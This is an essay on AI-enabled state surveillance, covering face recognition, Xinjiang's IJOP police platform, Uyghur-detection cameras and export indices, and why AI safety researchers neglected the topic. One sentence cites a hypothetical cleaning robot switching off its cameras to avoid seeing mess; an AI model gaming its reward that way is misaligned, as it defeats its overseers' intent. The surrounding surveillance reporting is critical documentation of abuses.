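# AI-enabled state surveillance and its place in existential-risk-focused AI safety

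## State surveillance, AI safety and the gap in question

AI surveillance is state monitoring in which software that learns from data identifies, matches or flags people. A camera that only records a street is an older kind of surveillance, but it becomes AI surveillance if such software names the people in the recording and alerts the police to one of them. The research field of AI safety took shape in the mid-2010s, largely around the separate worry that people would build very capable AI systems and fail to make them behave as intended.

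From about 2018, human-rights groups and think tanks documented AI surveillance in detail, mainly in Xinjiang in western China, where police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pool data on residents and flag people for investigation. They also tracked the technology in other countries. For example, the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, part of the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, covers 176 countries, though it does not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. AI safety researchers wrote little about this, though many had chosen their work because they feared AI could ruin humanity's future, and some of their colleagues listed AI-supported totalitarianism as a catastrophic risk. People disagree about why this gap arose and how wide it was.

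### What AI adds to surveillance

For decades, camera surveillance was limited by the need for people to watch the footage. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Jay Stanley (2019) cites a 2014 industry study that estimated the United States had one surveillance camera for every 8.1 people, or around 40 million cameras. If all of them ran day and night, they would produce about three hours of footage a day for every resident. Almost nobody watches it. Security experts at the Justice Department found that most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level after 20 minutes of watching a monitor. The cameras also belong to thousands of different owners, so following one person across a city takes many hours of human work. As Stanley summarizes it, video had become cheap to gather but remained expensive to analyze. Agencies could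 likewise store far more files and phone records than their officers could read.

Software that learns from examples removes the bottleneck. Stanley dates the change to about 2012, when deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks on many labeled examples) began to transform computer vision. By 2019 companies were selling products they said could detect loiterers, people walking the wrong way and abandoned bags. In *AI Has Made Video Surveillance Automated and Terrifying*, Bruce Schneier listed distraction, fatigue, training and the need for pay as human problems that computers don't have. Stanley compared the shift to water freezing. Cooling makes little difference until the water turns to ice, and a society in which a machine examines every frame similarly differs in kind from one with many unwatched cameras.

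Much of this was a forecast. Stanley had read scores of computer-vision papers to see what researchers were attempting, and admitted that some of it might never work. In 2019 it was still hard for computers to match a pedestrian on one camera with the same pedestrian on the next, a task that is easy for a guard with two monitors. But the forecast had a solid basis, because progress did not depend on police demand. Engineers were developing software to interpret video for cars and robots, and a program that can follow a pedestrian for a driverless car can follow one for a security service. Stanley has since written that the techniques behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are producing a new and more powerful generation of video analysis.

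### How face recognition works

Face recognition identifies a stranger from a picture in three steps. This account follows the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

Face recognition software first finds the face in an image, straightens it, and shrinks it to a square, often only 112 pixels on a side, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then converts the square into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, sometimes of tens of millions of people, until it produces similar templates for pictures of the same person and different templates for different people. In 2014, Facebook researchers showed how well this works by training a network on at least 800 photographs of each of 4,030 people.

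Next, the software compares the new template with stored ones. It treats each template as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures how far apart two arrows are, for example by using the angle between them. For templates *a* and *b*, the similarity *s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|) equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. A fast algorithm can search 12 million stored faces in a few hundredths of a second.

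Last, the operator sets a threshold *t*, and the system reports a match when the score *s* is at least *t*. Raising *t* reduces false matches but misses more of the people sought, a trade-off that CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* also describes. Each developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 19,000, and a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95 percent chance that the two faces belong to one person. Even if only one stranger in a million would reach the threshold, a search of 12 million strangers would return about a dozen wrong people. In criminal investigations, the police usually set no threshold. They receive a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not the person they want is in the database, and an officer chooses from the list.

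The accuracy of face recognition depends mostly on the photograph. The best algorithms of 2023 find the right entry among 12 million in 99.9 percent of searches when the pictures are standardized and well lit and the people cooperate. Face recognition is less reliable on street images. In 2013 it failed to identify the Boston Marathon bombers, although government databases held their photographs. When researchers repeated two of the searches with recent algorithms, every algorithm tested found the bomber from one blurred picture with the chin hidden, and ten of them ranked him first. None did from a second picture, which was blurred, shadowed and taken from above. A state that photographs its whole population for identity cards and films people face-on at checkpoints can get good pictures most of the time.

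### Existential risk and the people who worked on it

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. He counted a risk as existential only if it would affect all of humanity and leave no chance of recovery.

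Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but "endurable", since humanity could eventually recover, even if many of the persecuted could not. By that standard, a police state in one region is not an existential risk, however cruel it is, but a global police state that could never fall would be. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish, lists permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction. The definition therefore excludes surveillance as a present abuse but includes it as a possible route to permanent tyranny. How closely present abuses are connected to that outcome is an empirical question.

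Between 2015 and 2020, two groups of researchers worked on existential risk from AI. One group, in alignment research, did technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The standard early list of problems was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its cameras.

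AI governance research studies the institutions, laws and politics around AI. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) distinguishes safety, which concerns how people build AI, from governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Dafoe led a governance research center at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005. Dafoe listed that institute as a place where people worked on safety, along with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. The governance and safety groups knew each other, and Dafoe thanked Amodei and Olah, among others, for comments, conversations and related work.

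Most of this AI safety work was new. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, then the founding of OpenAI that December and of the Berkeley center in August 2016. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications and found a marked rise from 2015 on and a severe shortage of research on concrete policy.

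Money and recruits also came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or a career will do the most good. They rank problems by scale, by how few people work on them, and by how open they are to progress. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement, published its case for funding work on the risks of advanced AI. Dafoe addressed his agenda to readers who put extreme stakes first, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the movement as a heavy influence on the direction of safety research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community grew through career advice, web forums, forecasts, papers and prize competitions, any of which could give a newcomer a sense of which problems mattered.

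AI ethics formed as a separate field in the same years, with its own conferences and more attention to the people on whom institutions were already using AI, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Whether surveillance ever belonged to AI safety therefore depends partly on what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. Work to reduce harms from AI-enabled surveillance plainly meets that definition, but they argue that safety researchers and organizations often think and talk in ways that do not fit it.

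### Accident, misuse and the system that obeys

Much of the gap follows the distinction between accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system does something that the people in charge of it did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. In misuse, a person does harm with a working system, for example by faking a video of a politician to disrupt an election. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe reported in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that this division had become the prevailing one, and thought it too narrow. They argued that AI can also do damage by changing the situation in which people act, with no malfunction and no obvious villain. One of their examples was the erosion of privacy as data become easier to collect and sell.

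A state that tracks its critics with face recognition is a case of misuse, at least in the eyes of the critics. It is hardly ever an accident. Suppose a police chief wants the names of everyone who went to a banned meeting, and the software supplies them, all correct. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", H being the operator. Here the police chief is H and has no complaint. Had the software named the wrong people, an engineer could have set about fixing it, and the repaired system would have served the chief better. (Christiano adds that the word hardly applies to very simple systems, and a program that compares faces may well be too simple to be "trying" to do anything. That makes it no more misaligned.)

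*Aligned with Whom?*, by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), provides terms for this problem. It distinguishes direct alignment, with the operator's goals, from social alignment, with the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. In one pair of examples, a man called Mark builds a program to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarized. This is a failure of direct alignment if the result dismays Mark, and of social alignment if he finds out and carries on. The program and its effects are the same in both cases, so inspecting the code could not tell them apart.

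Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as one example of a harm that an operator imposes on other people, and they suggest that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to be worth any benefit. For such cases they look to law, norms and regulation more than to better engineering. That remedy is harder to rely on when the operator is the government, which writes the laws and may claim to speak for society. They recognize this danger, warning that someone who sets out to serve everyone's wishes becomes a dictator if he is wrong about what those wishes are, and that without a democratic process nothing corrects him.

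None of this proves that alignment researchers had to exclude surveillance. Christiano acknowledged that his definition was narrower than others in use. Korinek and Balwit point out that several well-known definitions refer to "our" goals or "human" values without specifying whose. If researchers had taken "our" to include the people under surveillance, they could have counted the police chief's software as an alignment failure.

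### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for why people worried about existential risk from AI wrote so little about state surveillance, the most thoroughly documented way governments were already using AI against their own citizens.

- The subject was studied under other names, since governance researchers such as Dafoe wrote about it as "robust totalitarianism" and as a matter of domestic politics.
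- It was not seen, because the field drew on too narrow a range of people, few of whom had reason to fear the police.
- It was left out on purpose, by researchers who knew of such harms and chose to work on accidents, as Amodei and colleagues did in a clause of their 2016 paper.

The charge of blindness is usually part of a larger dispute between the ethics and alignment sides of AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas (2024) set out the ethics side's criticisms, including that alignment is dominated by a homogeneous group of highly educated, mostly white men who overlook what others would find urgent. They present both camps as stereotypes, then argue that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out. This matters here because an explanation that fits an engineer at Google Brain in 2016 may not fit a political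 scientist at Oxford in 2018.

A field can also notice a problem and do nothing. A researcher might read about Xinjiang in 2019, be appalled, assume that human-rights lawyers are dealing with it, and go back to work on reward functions. "Blindness" is the wrong word for this, since the researcher read the article, but "choice" is not quite right either if they never weighed the subject against their own work. If a whole field did the same, it would neglect the subject without anyone having decided to, and the published record would look the same as if nobody had known about it. A sentence in a paper that sets privacy aside proves only that someone thought of privacy, however briefly.

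## What investigators found in Xinjiang

From late 2016 the Chinese government sent Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang to "political education" camps without trial. By 2019, credible estimates put the number in the camps at up to one million, out of a Turkic Muslim population of about 13 million. Outsiders learned in stages how the police picked these people, first from purchasing notices and interviews, then from a police phone app and leaked files.

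Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), published in February, was the first account of the IJOP. It drew on procurement notices that the Xinjiang police had posted online since August 2016 and on interviews with people who knew the system. The system's supplier belonged to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016, CETC had announced a contract for a program to predict terrorism by collecting data on citizens' everyday behavior and flagging anything unusual.

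According to the notices, the IJOP collected footage from security cameras, some with face recognition, at places such as schools, supermarkets and the homes of religious figures. Wifi sniffers supplied the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers, and checkpoints supplied license plates and identity card numbers. The system also drew on health, banking, family-planning and legal records. Officials gathered much of the rest by hand. Teams visited homes, as often as every day if they considered a family untrustworthy, and asked about relatives, neighbors and political views. One businessman showed the researchers a form he had filled out for the IJOP in 2017, with questions about how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he had visited any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

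Two interviewees had watched the IJOP generate lists of people for the police to round up. In 2018, little was known about how it chose them. A village work team had written online that the system flagged people who let their phone service lapse without a reason. A police researcher who worked on a similar platform in one county said that if a farmer who usually bought 5 kilos of fertilizer suddenly bought 15, an officer would visit him.

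### The police app

Human Rights Watch learned much more from the app that officers used to communicate with the IJOP. It obtained a copy in early 2018, when anyone could download it, and later that year brought in Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the police servers. They rebuilt many of the app's screens from its code and read the code directly where a screen would not load. A person who knew the app recognized the screenshots. CETC did not reply to a letter. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

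Officers used the app to collect personal data, report anything they found suspicious and carry out investigations that the central system assigned to them. The data included blood type, height to the centimeter and the color of a person's car. In some settings, such as street stops, the officer also had to say whether the person belonged to one of 36 problematic types. Human Rights Watch noted that these types included people who had stopped using smartphones and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm."

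The investigations reveal most about how the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) worked. Since July 2016, gas stations in Xinjiang had read each car's license plate and made the driver swipe an identity card. If the card did not belong to the car's registered owner, for example because the driver had borrowed the car, the IJOP alerted an officer. The officer had to find out why, pick a reason from a menu and decide whether the case was suspicious enough for the police to look further. The officer's response then went back to the central system.

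Many other things set off an alert, such as a phone disappearing from the network or a household using more electricity than normal. For electricity alerts, the officer's menu of explanations included new appliances, renovation and farming. The system also flagged people who had left the area where they were registered, and people who had stayed abroad "too long," though no Chinese law sets a limit. Some people were flagged because of their relatives, for example when a family member had opened a new phone account. During many of these visits, officers had to check for any of 51 internet tools, though using them was not a crime under Chinese law. Most were foreign messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and the list also included software for getting around censorship.

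Some checkpoints had equipment that recorded identifiers from people's phones as they walked through, without their knowledge. When a face, phone or identity card matched an entry in the system, the officer was instructed to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them on the spot. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in a police detention center. A week after his release, he walked into a shopping mall and an orange alarm went off. At the police station, officers advised him to stay out of public places.

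The app also monitored the officers who used it, logging their location when they submitted information and scoring them on how well they completed their tasks. Ethnic minority officials who performed poorly risked being detained for disloyalty.

Human Rights Watch examined only one version of the app, dated November 2017. It did not examine the central system, which it described as largely a black box. The code shows which cases the police wanted to investigate, but not how often each alert went out or how many people lost their freedom as a result.

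### From flag to detention

Leaked documents supplied some of those numbers. The Irish Times' *China Cables* describes a bulletin dated June 25, 2017, that covers six days of the system's use in southern Xinjiang. The IJOP had flagged 24,412 people as suspicious. After officials checked them, the police sent 15,683 to "education and training" centers and criminally detained another 706. About two-thirds of those flagged were therefore confined within days. The linguists and Xinjiang specialists who examined the files for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) were confident that the files were genuine. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news."

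A second leak gave reasons for individual detentions. In August 2020 Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a spreadsheet, "List of IJOP Trainees," that a source in Xinjiang had supplied in late 2018. It named more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, with the date of each detention, a sentence or two on the reason, and the number of the batch in which the IJOP had flagged them. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that, when the organization checked the list, Uyghurs abroad identified 18 of the names as close relatives. Researchers also found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging app WeChat, and most of those accounts had photographs, names or locations consistent with Uyghurs from Aksu.

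Investigators also called a foreign number on the list, and a woman answered. According to the list, her sister, "Ms. T," was in detention because the IJOP had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries." Ms. T had received four calls from that number in March 2017, and the list gave the length of each to the second. Most of the other people listed had also come under suspicion because of their calls, their relatives or the people they traveled with. Other entries give reasons such as repeatedly switching off a phone, having too many children, or being born after 1980.

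Human Rights Watch presented the list as a demonstration of automated repression. That description fits cases like Ms. T's, since no officer could have searched a whole prefecture's call records for foreign numbers. It fits less well for a man detained partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, decades before an app could have logged it. A neighbor, an old police file or the man himself must have supplied that fact, and an official must have considered it worth using.

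An official who had helped run the system described to Human Rights Watch in 2019 how unevenly people applied it. At first, the official said, the police arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos. Then each area got a quota, and officers began to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbors. Later, worn out by the number of alerts, officials coached people through the interviews. When the system lost track of a villager, for example, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, report that all was well. The same alert could send one person to a camp and have no effect on another, depending on the quota and on how tired the officer was.

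### Cameras that sort by ethnicity

The app hardly used ethnicity. Most of the behavior it treated as suspicious was unrelated to a person's origin or religion, and the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang. But in April 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese police were using face recognition software on cameras to look specifically for Uyghurs and record their movements. According to Hong Kong Free Press's (2019) summary of the report, police did this in wealthy cities such as Hangzhou, well outside Xinjiang, and one city had run 500,000 scans in a month to check whether residents were Uyghurs.

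Ethnicity detection software sorts faces into categories, so unlike face recognition, it doesn't need a stored photograph of the particular person. Conor Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, stressed that vendors often sell it as an extra feature of face recognition, although it takes separate work to build. Developers have to collect thousands of Uyghur faces and label them by hand, probably over thousands of hours, so they can't build a Uyghur detector by accident.

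Healy works for IPVM, an American research and news organization that covers the surveillance industry, and wrote the report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. His best evidence of demand is what the police asked to buy. A draft standard from the Ministry of Public Security listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes that cameras should recognize. The ministry never published the draft, and its published standards mention only "ethnicity," but police in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu, all far from Kashgar, specified Uyghurs in their tenders. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings," which could alert police whenever a camera's software judged that a passer-by was Uyghur. Healy also lists patents from several companies, but these are weaker evidence because companies patent many things they never sell.

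IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) reported the finding that drew the most attention. IPVM had found a confidential report on Huawei's website, dated January 8, 2018, about a test of face recognition software from Megvii, a Chinese company, running on Huawei equipment. The report listed a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions that had passed. Huawei deleted the file after IPVM asked about it. Huawei said that this was only a test and that the software had seen no real-world use. Megvii said that its products were not designed to target ethnic groups. The report mentions no place where the software was running, so it does not contradict Huawei's claim. However, IPVM had already identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used similar software.

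Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, had offered a camera on its Chinese website that could recognize ethnicity ("such as Uyghur, Han") and other attributes with at least 90 percent accuracy. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* reports that the company acknowledged the feature and said it had removed it. But The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* describes a contract on the island of Hainan in which, according to an IPVM specialist, Uyghur detection was part of the standard configuration. In November 2023, after IPVM asked about alerts for students from ethnic minorities during the "fasting month" at a university in Fujian, Hikvision's *Partner Letter* again denied that the company offered minority recognition.

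These systems may not have worked well. IPVM expected Uyghur detection to be unreliable because it depends on subtle facial differences that are hard to see on video. Even good software would wrongly flag many people in a city with few Uyghurs.

In a hypothetical city outside Xinjiang, five million people pass the cameras, and 5,000 of them are Uyghur. The software correctly labels 99 percent of Uyghurs and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 4,950 Uyghurs, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 4,995,000 people, or 49,950. Only about 9 percent of the flags (4,950 of 54,900) are correct. With 90 percent accuracy, the minimum that Hikvision advertised, the software would flag 4,500 Uyghurs and 499,500 other people, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

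The result reverses where Uyghurs are the majority. If 80 percent of a district's five million people were Uyghur, the same share as in the part of Aksu that the leaked list covers, the 99-percent software would flag 3,960,000 Uyghurs and only 10,000 other people. Almost every flag would be correct, but a correct flag is what endangers a Uyghur at a checkpoint. An engineer who reduced the false alarms in the first city would only make the police better at finding Uyghurs.

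### How much of this was AI

Only part of the surveillance system in Xinjiang relied on software that learns from data, though news reports often described all of it as AI. Face recognition and sorting faces by ethnicity needed such software because nobody could hand-code the rules for telling one face from another.

Much of the flagging was far simpler. Human Rights Watch concluded that a large part of the IJOP seemed to run on "if a, then b" rules. One rule called for an investigation if the person buying gas was not the car's registered owner, and another if a phone had gone off the network. An official chose each rule, and a programmer with the data and an ordinary database could have implemented it in the 1990s. A few cases are harder to classify. The system might have identified "unusual" electricity use with a fixed limit or with a statistical model that had learned each household's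 habits, and the app's code doesn't show which. Researchers linked to CETC and the police had published papers on predictive policing algorithms, including one on electricity. Human Rights Watch could not tell how much the central system used such methods, and suspected that it was less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised.

A later Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), similarly found that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state and had brought predictive policing to the country. According to a summary of the investigation on MarketBeat, the Chinese firm Landasoft, a former IBM agent, copied IBM's i2 software and used it as the basis for a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. Analysts use i2 mainly to chart links between people, phones and events, which does not require machine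 learning. Leaked emails indicate that IBM's agents sold i2 to the Xinjiang police, although IBM said it had no record of any sale to the Public Security Bureau in question.

The Xinjiang system, the most notorious in the record, was only partly an AI problem. Machine-learning software helped identify people at checkpoints, but in many cases a rule written by an official determined whether someone was a suspect, and the police then decided how to respond. Removing face recognition would have made people harder to track, but the identity cards, phone records, home visits and camps would have remained, and an identity card number was enough to link most of the files.

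This gives some support to a researcher who looked at Xinjiang in 2019 and saw a problem of police power more than of machine learning. But the ethnic alarms plainly used machine learning, and the police in Hangzhou could not have searched for Uyghurs on that scale without it. The authorities also intended to go beyond simple rules. In 2017 CETC and the police set up a laboratory in Urumqi, and its list of research topics suggests that they wanted to use phone and checkpoint data to learn whom people met, where they went and what they were likely to do next.

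### Language models for Uyghur and Tibetan

Machine learning has since taken on a larger role. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Chinese state used newer AI systems between 2023 and 2025. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, produced the report with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. The researchers used procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and their own tests of Chinese chatbots. They found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, scanning posts and deleting banned material within seconds. However, more than 100 job advertisements for censors indicate that companies still need people to make political and cultural judgments.

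Censorship software of this kind runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Commercial models work poorly in minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans in a population of 1.4 billion, and not all of them read or speak their group's language, so companies have little reason to spend money on good models for Uyghur or Tibetan. Millions of people could therefore post in languages that the software could not reliably censor.

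In 2023 China's Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its main research areas is using these models to analyze public opinion among those minorities. Its researchers collect posts from minority regions and from countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes, and extract meaning from the text, pictures, emoticons and videos. The laboratory plans to build a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control" that would detect emerging topics, track them, gauge sentiment and issue early warnings. It says on its website that people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity. In June 2025 the authorities in Lhasa announced a project to promote Tibetan-language models, citing the city's development and long-term stability.

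Ryan and colleagues are more certain of what the minority-language systems are for than of whether they are in use. They describe the systems as under development and in some cases in testing, and call their evidence "necessarily partial" because China publishes little about such work. They have nothing comparable to the Aksu List yet, and their evidence does not show that police detained anyone because a language model analyzed a Uyghur message. Their evidence on satellites is weaker still. A satellite launched for Xinjiang can analyze images on board and passes over the region's highways and borders, but its developers named farming and tourism among its uses as well as security.

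Even so, the language models would change what the police can do. The IJOP could record that Ms. T had received four calls from abroad, and for how many seconds, without analyzing what was said. With a model that can process Uyghur, the police could sort conversations by their content. Such models would also bring the subject closer to mainstream AI research than the IJOP's rules did, because they are the same kind of system that alignment researchers study.

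### The government's justification

Chinese officials describe surveillance in Xinjiang as a defense against separatism, terrorism and religious extremism, which they call the "three evil forces." They point to real violence, notably the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. The embassy in London told journalists that the camps were vocational centers for preventing terrorism and had nothing to do with religious groups. IPVM noted in 2019 that the state newspaper *Global Times* had called the surveillance "necessary to counter terrorism."

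China's Foreign Ministry responded to the Huawei story by calling IPVM's report "purely slander." It said that police in America and Europe use the same technology, that China goes no further than they do, and that face recognition reduces crime and does not target any ethnic group. American and European police do use face recognition, but the claim about ethnic groups is hard to reconcile with tenders in which Chinese police requested cameras that could pick out Uyghurs.

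Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting genuine terrorism was not a central aim of the IJOP, and found the word "terrorism" in only one of the app's feedback forms. The app does give the terrorism argument some support, since officers had orders to look for violent videos on phones and to watch the families of people who had blown themselves up. The police have also credited the system with solving crimes, though the two cases they publicized involved a petty thief and an unlawful financial transaction. On the Aksu List, officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about one detention in ten. They did not accuse any of those people of committing or planning violence, and about four in five of them were listed because of something a relative had done.

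## How AI surveillance exports were documented

For Xinjiang, investigators could study a police app and leaked files. Researchers tracking surveillance exports rarely had such material, so they relied on internet scans, news reports and sellers' announcements. Most of the tools easiest to detect remotely were not AI.

### Spyware, web filters and a chat app

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has spent years tracing surveillance and censorship tools online. Its *Hide and Seek* (2018) describes a two-year scan for servers linked to Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. The researchers found 1,091 matching addresses, grouped some of them into 36 systems that each seemed to have a separate operator, and traced suspected operations to 45 countries. Privacy International's *NSO Group Pegasus spyware found operating in 45 countries*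 adds that at least ten operators appeared to be spying across borders. Pegasus infects a phone when its owner taps a link, then sends the operator the phone's private data and messages, and it doesn't need machine learning to do this.

In *Planet Netsweeper*, Dalek, Gill and colleagues (2018) applied a similar method to web filters. They scanned every address on the internet, found filters made by the Canadian company Netsweeper in 30 countries, and studied ten of them closely, including Bahrain, Pakistan and Yemen. An internet provider picks categories such as gambling or hate speech, and the filter blocks every site that Netsweeper has put in them. One category, "Alternative Lifestyles," seemed to exist largely to block gay and lesbian sites, including those of HIV prevention groups. Netsweeper said its software categorized 22 million new web addresses a day, a process that may well involve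 machine learning. But the software sorts web pages, and its main use in these countries was censorship rather than surveillance.

Citizen Lab's work on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, came closer to AI surveillance. *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) explained how the app filtered pictures that people posted to their contacts. One program extracted any text from a picture and checked it for sensitive words. Another compared the picture with a blacklist, and the researchers concluded that this program did not use machine learning to classify what the picture showed.

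Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) tested whether WeChat also monitored people outside China, whose messages it did not censor. Monitoring alone leaves no visible trace, so the researchers used WeChat's censorship of Chinese accounts to detect it. WeChat computes a short code, called a hash, from each file's contents. If the code is on a list, WeChat instantly blocks the file from reaching accounts registered in China. The researchers took a banned cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and made new copies by adding random data, which changed the code but not the picture. They sent 60 copies among accounts registered to Canadian phone numbers, and a minute later sent the same copies to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 60 instantly, which indicated that it had already analyzed them when they were sent among the Canadian accounts.

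Of another 60 copies that went straight to the group with the Chinese account, WeChat blocked 49. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. WeChat also instantly blocked all three text documents that had first passed between Canadian accounts, and none of at least 100 that had not. The company had evidently analyzed the foreigners' files and added their codes to its list. Citizen Lab wrote that such files "train" the censorship system, but adding a code to a list is not machine-learning training.

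These investigations therefore revealed little about AI exports, and their methods were hard to adapt for that purpose. Researchers can detect spyware servers and web filters remotely because these respond to requests over the internet, which face recognition software in a police control room doesn't need to do.

### Counting countries

Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2018* that 18 of the 65 countries it assessed had AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. About a year later, Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), which introduced the AIGS Index, put the figure at 47 of the same 65.

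Part of the increase Feldstein reported was probably real, but the two counts came from separate searches, and some of his sources dated from as early as 2012. He wrote that it was nearly impossible to say which systems were in use in any given year. Some of the 29 additional countries may therefore have already had the technology at the time of the first count.

Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers to cover the index's 176 countries. They searched news articles, company documents, academic papers and other public material in several languages, mostly from 2017 to 2019. They ranked sources by reliability and accepted blogs and similar pages only when several other sources agreed. For each country, the main variable was whether there was documented evidence of AI surveillance, recorded as yes or no. They also recorded the types of surveillance and the companies that supplied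 it. Feldstein decided against scoring how heavily each government used the technology, because so little was known that the scores would mostly have reflected the researchers' biases.

Seventy-five countries were using AI surveillance. Of these, 64 had face recognition and 56 had safe city platforms, which join a city's cameras, sensors and police databases in one command center. Fifty-two had smart policing software, which analyzes data to help with investigations or predict crime. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei supplying at least 50. The largest supplier outside China was NEC of Japan, with 14. American companies together supplied 32, led by IBM with 11.

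### Why democracies came out ahead

According to the index, 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies, which looks odd given the surveillance in Xinjiang. Electoral democracies and electoral autocracies, the two groups in between, were both at 41 percent. Advanced democracies rank highest largely because the index counts whether a country uses AI surveillance, not how intensively. In 2017 Huawei gave the northern French town of Valenciennes a demonstration system, with better cameras and software to detect unusual movements. A system like that is enough for a country to be counted as a user, and China's national network is counted the same way.

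Suppose five of ten democracies each run face recognition on 100 cameras in one city, while four of ten autocracies each run it on 100,000 cameras nationwide. The index would report 50 percent for the democracies and 40 percent for the autocracies, although the autocracies have 800 times as many cameras.

Differences in wealth and secrecy between countries probably widened the gap. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had AI surveillance, which Feldstein attributed mostly to their weak technological infrastructure. Searching public documents also works best where governments publish contracts and reporters can ask about them. Feldstein left out Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan because the evidence was too thin to verify, though he left out Peru for the same reason.

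Feldstein concluded that a country's type of government is a poor predictor of whether it will buy the technology, and that military spending is a better one, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had it. He did not conclude that democracies watch their people more, and he wrote that autocratic governments were more prone to abuse the technology. The index has no data on abuse, so he had to base that judgment on reports about particular countries. A safety researcher who read only the headline figures in 2019 would have learned that the technology had spread widely, but almost nothing about whom it had harmed.

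### IPVM's objections

IPVM, which researches the surveillance industry and later exposed Huawei's "Uyghur alarm" test, examined Feldstein's sources soon after publication. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, it argued that the index contained errors in both directions.

The index missed a great deal of AI. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. One face recognition camera that it deployed in Xinjiang was also for sale online in the United States. The index also counted equipment that was not AI. Some of its evidence for China and South Korea came from 2009 case studies of simple network cameras made by Axis, a Swedish company. One source on Canada described sensors that detect leaks in water pipes, and another was about shopping malls.

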